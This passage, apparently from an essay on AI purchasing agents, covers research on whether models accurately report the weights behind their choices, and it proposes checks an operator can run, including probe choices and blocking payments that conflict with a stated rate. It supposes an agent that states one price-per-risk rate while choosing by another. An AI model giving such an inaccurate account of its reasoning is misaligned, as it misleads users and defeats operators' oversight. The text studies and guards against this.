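Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that training can make models report more accurately how they weigh criteria. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights on five attributes of something like a flat or a holiday. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When the researchers then asked for the weights, the models' answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and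 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. After further training on examples of accurate reports, both correlations rose to about 0.75. The models also got better at reporting weights they had not been trained to use, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest figure the researchers cite for people is about 0.80.

Both studies used models that are now old or small, and newer ones may describe their choices more accurately. Even a high correlation between stated and actual weights wouldn't be enough to rely on for a purchase, because it shows only that the stated weights tend to be high where the actual ones are. An agent could state a price weight of 0.6, which leads to B, but choose as if it were 0.7, which leads to A.

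A single stated rate may also fail to describe the agent's judgments. If a model values one machine at $500 for a user and another at $650, it should also rate swapping them with a $150 payment as an even trade. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* ran checks of this kind and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

An operator can test a stated rate by giving the agent a few extra choices. Suppose the agent says it valued each percentage point of failure risk at $24. The operator offers it a $400 machine with a failure risk of 18% and a $600 machine with a risk of 8%. The second costs $20 more per point of risk removed, so the agent should buy it. If the second machine's price rises to $680, the difference is $28 per point, and the agent should switch to the cheaper one. If the agent doesn't switch until the price reaches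 $900, its choices imply a rate of about $50 per point, and the rate it gave the user was wrong. With more criteria, the operator can estimate the weights from many choices, as Kireyev did for hotels. The test should use the same prompt and user information as the live agent, since Reusens and colleagues found that both can shift the rates considerably.

One purchase can sometimes expose a false statement. At $24 per point, B beats C by $98, so an agent that buys C and reports that rate must have made a mistake or used some other rate or criterion. Software can check this before every payment. Buying B is much weaker evidence that the reported rate is true, because any rate between $14 and $56.67 would lead to the same choice. It is safer to rank the machines using the stated rate and block payment for any machine but the top-ranked one.
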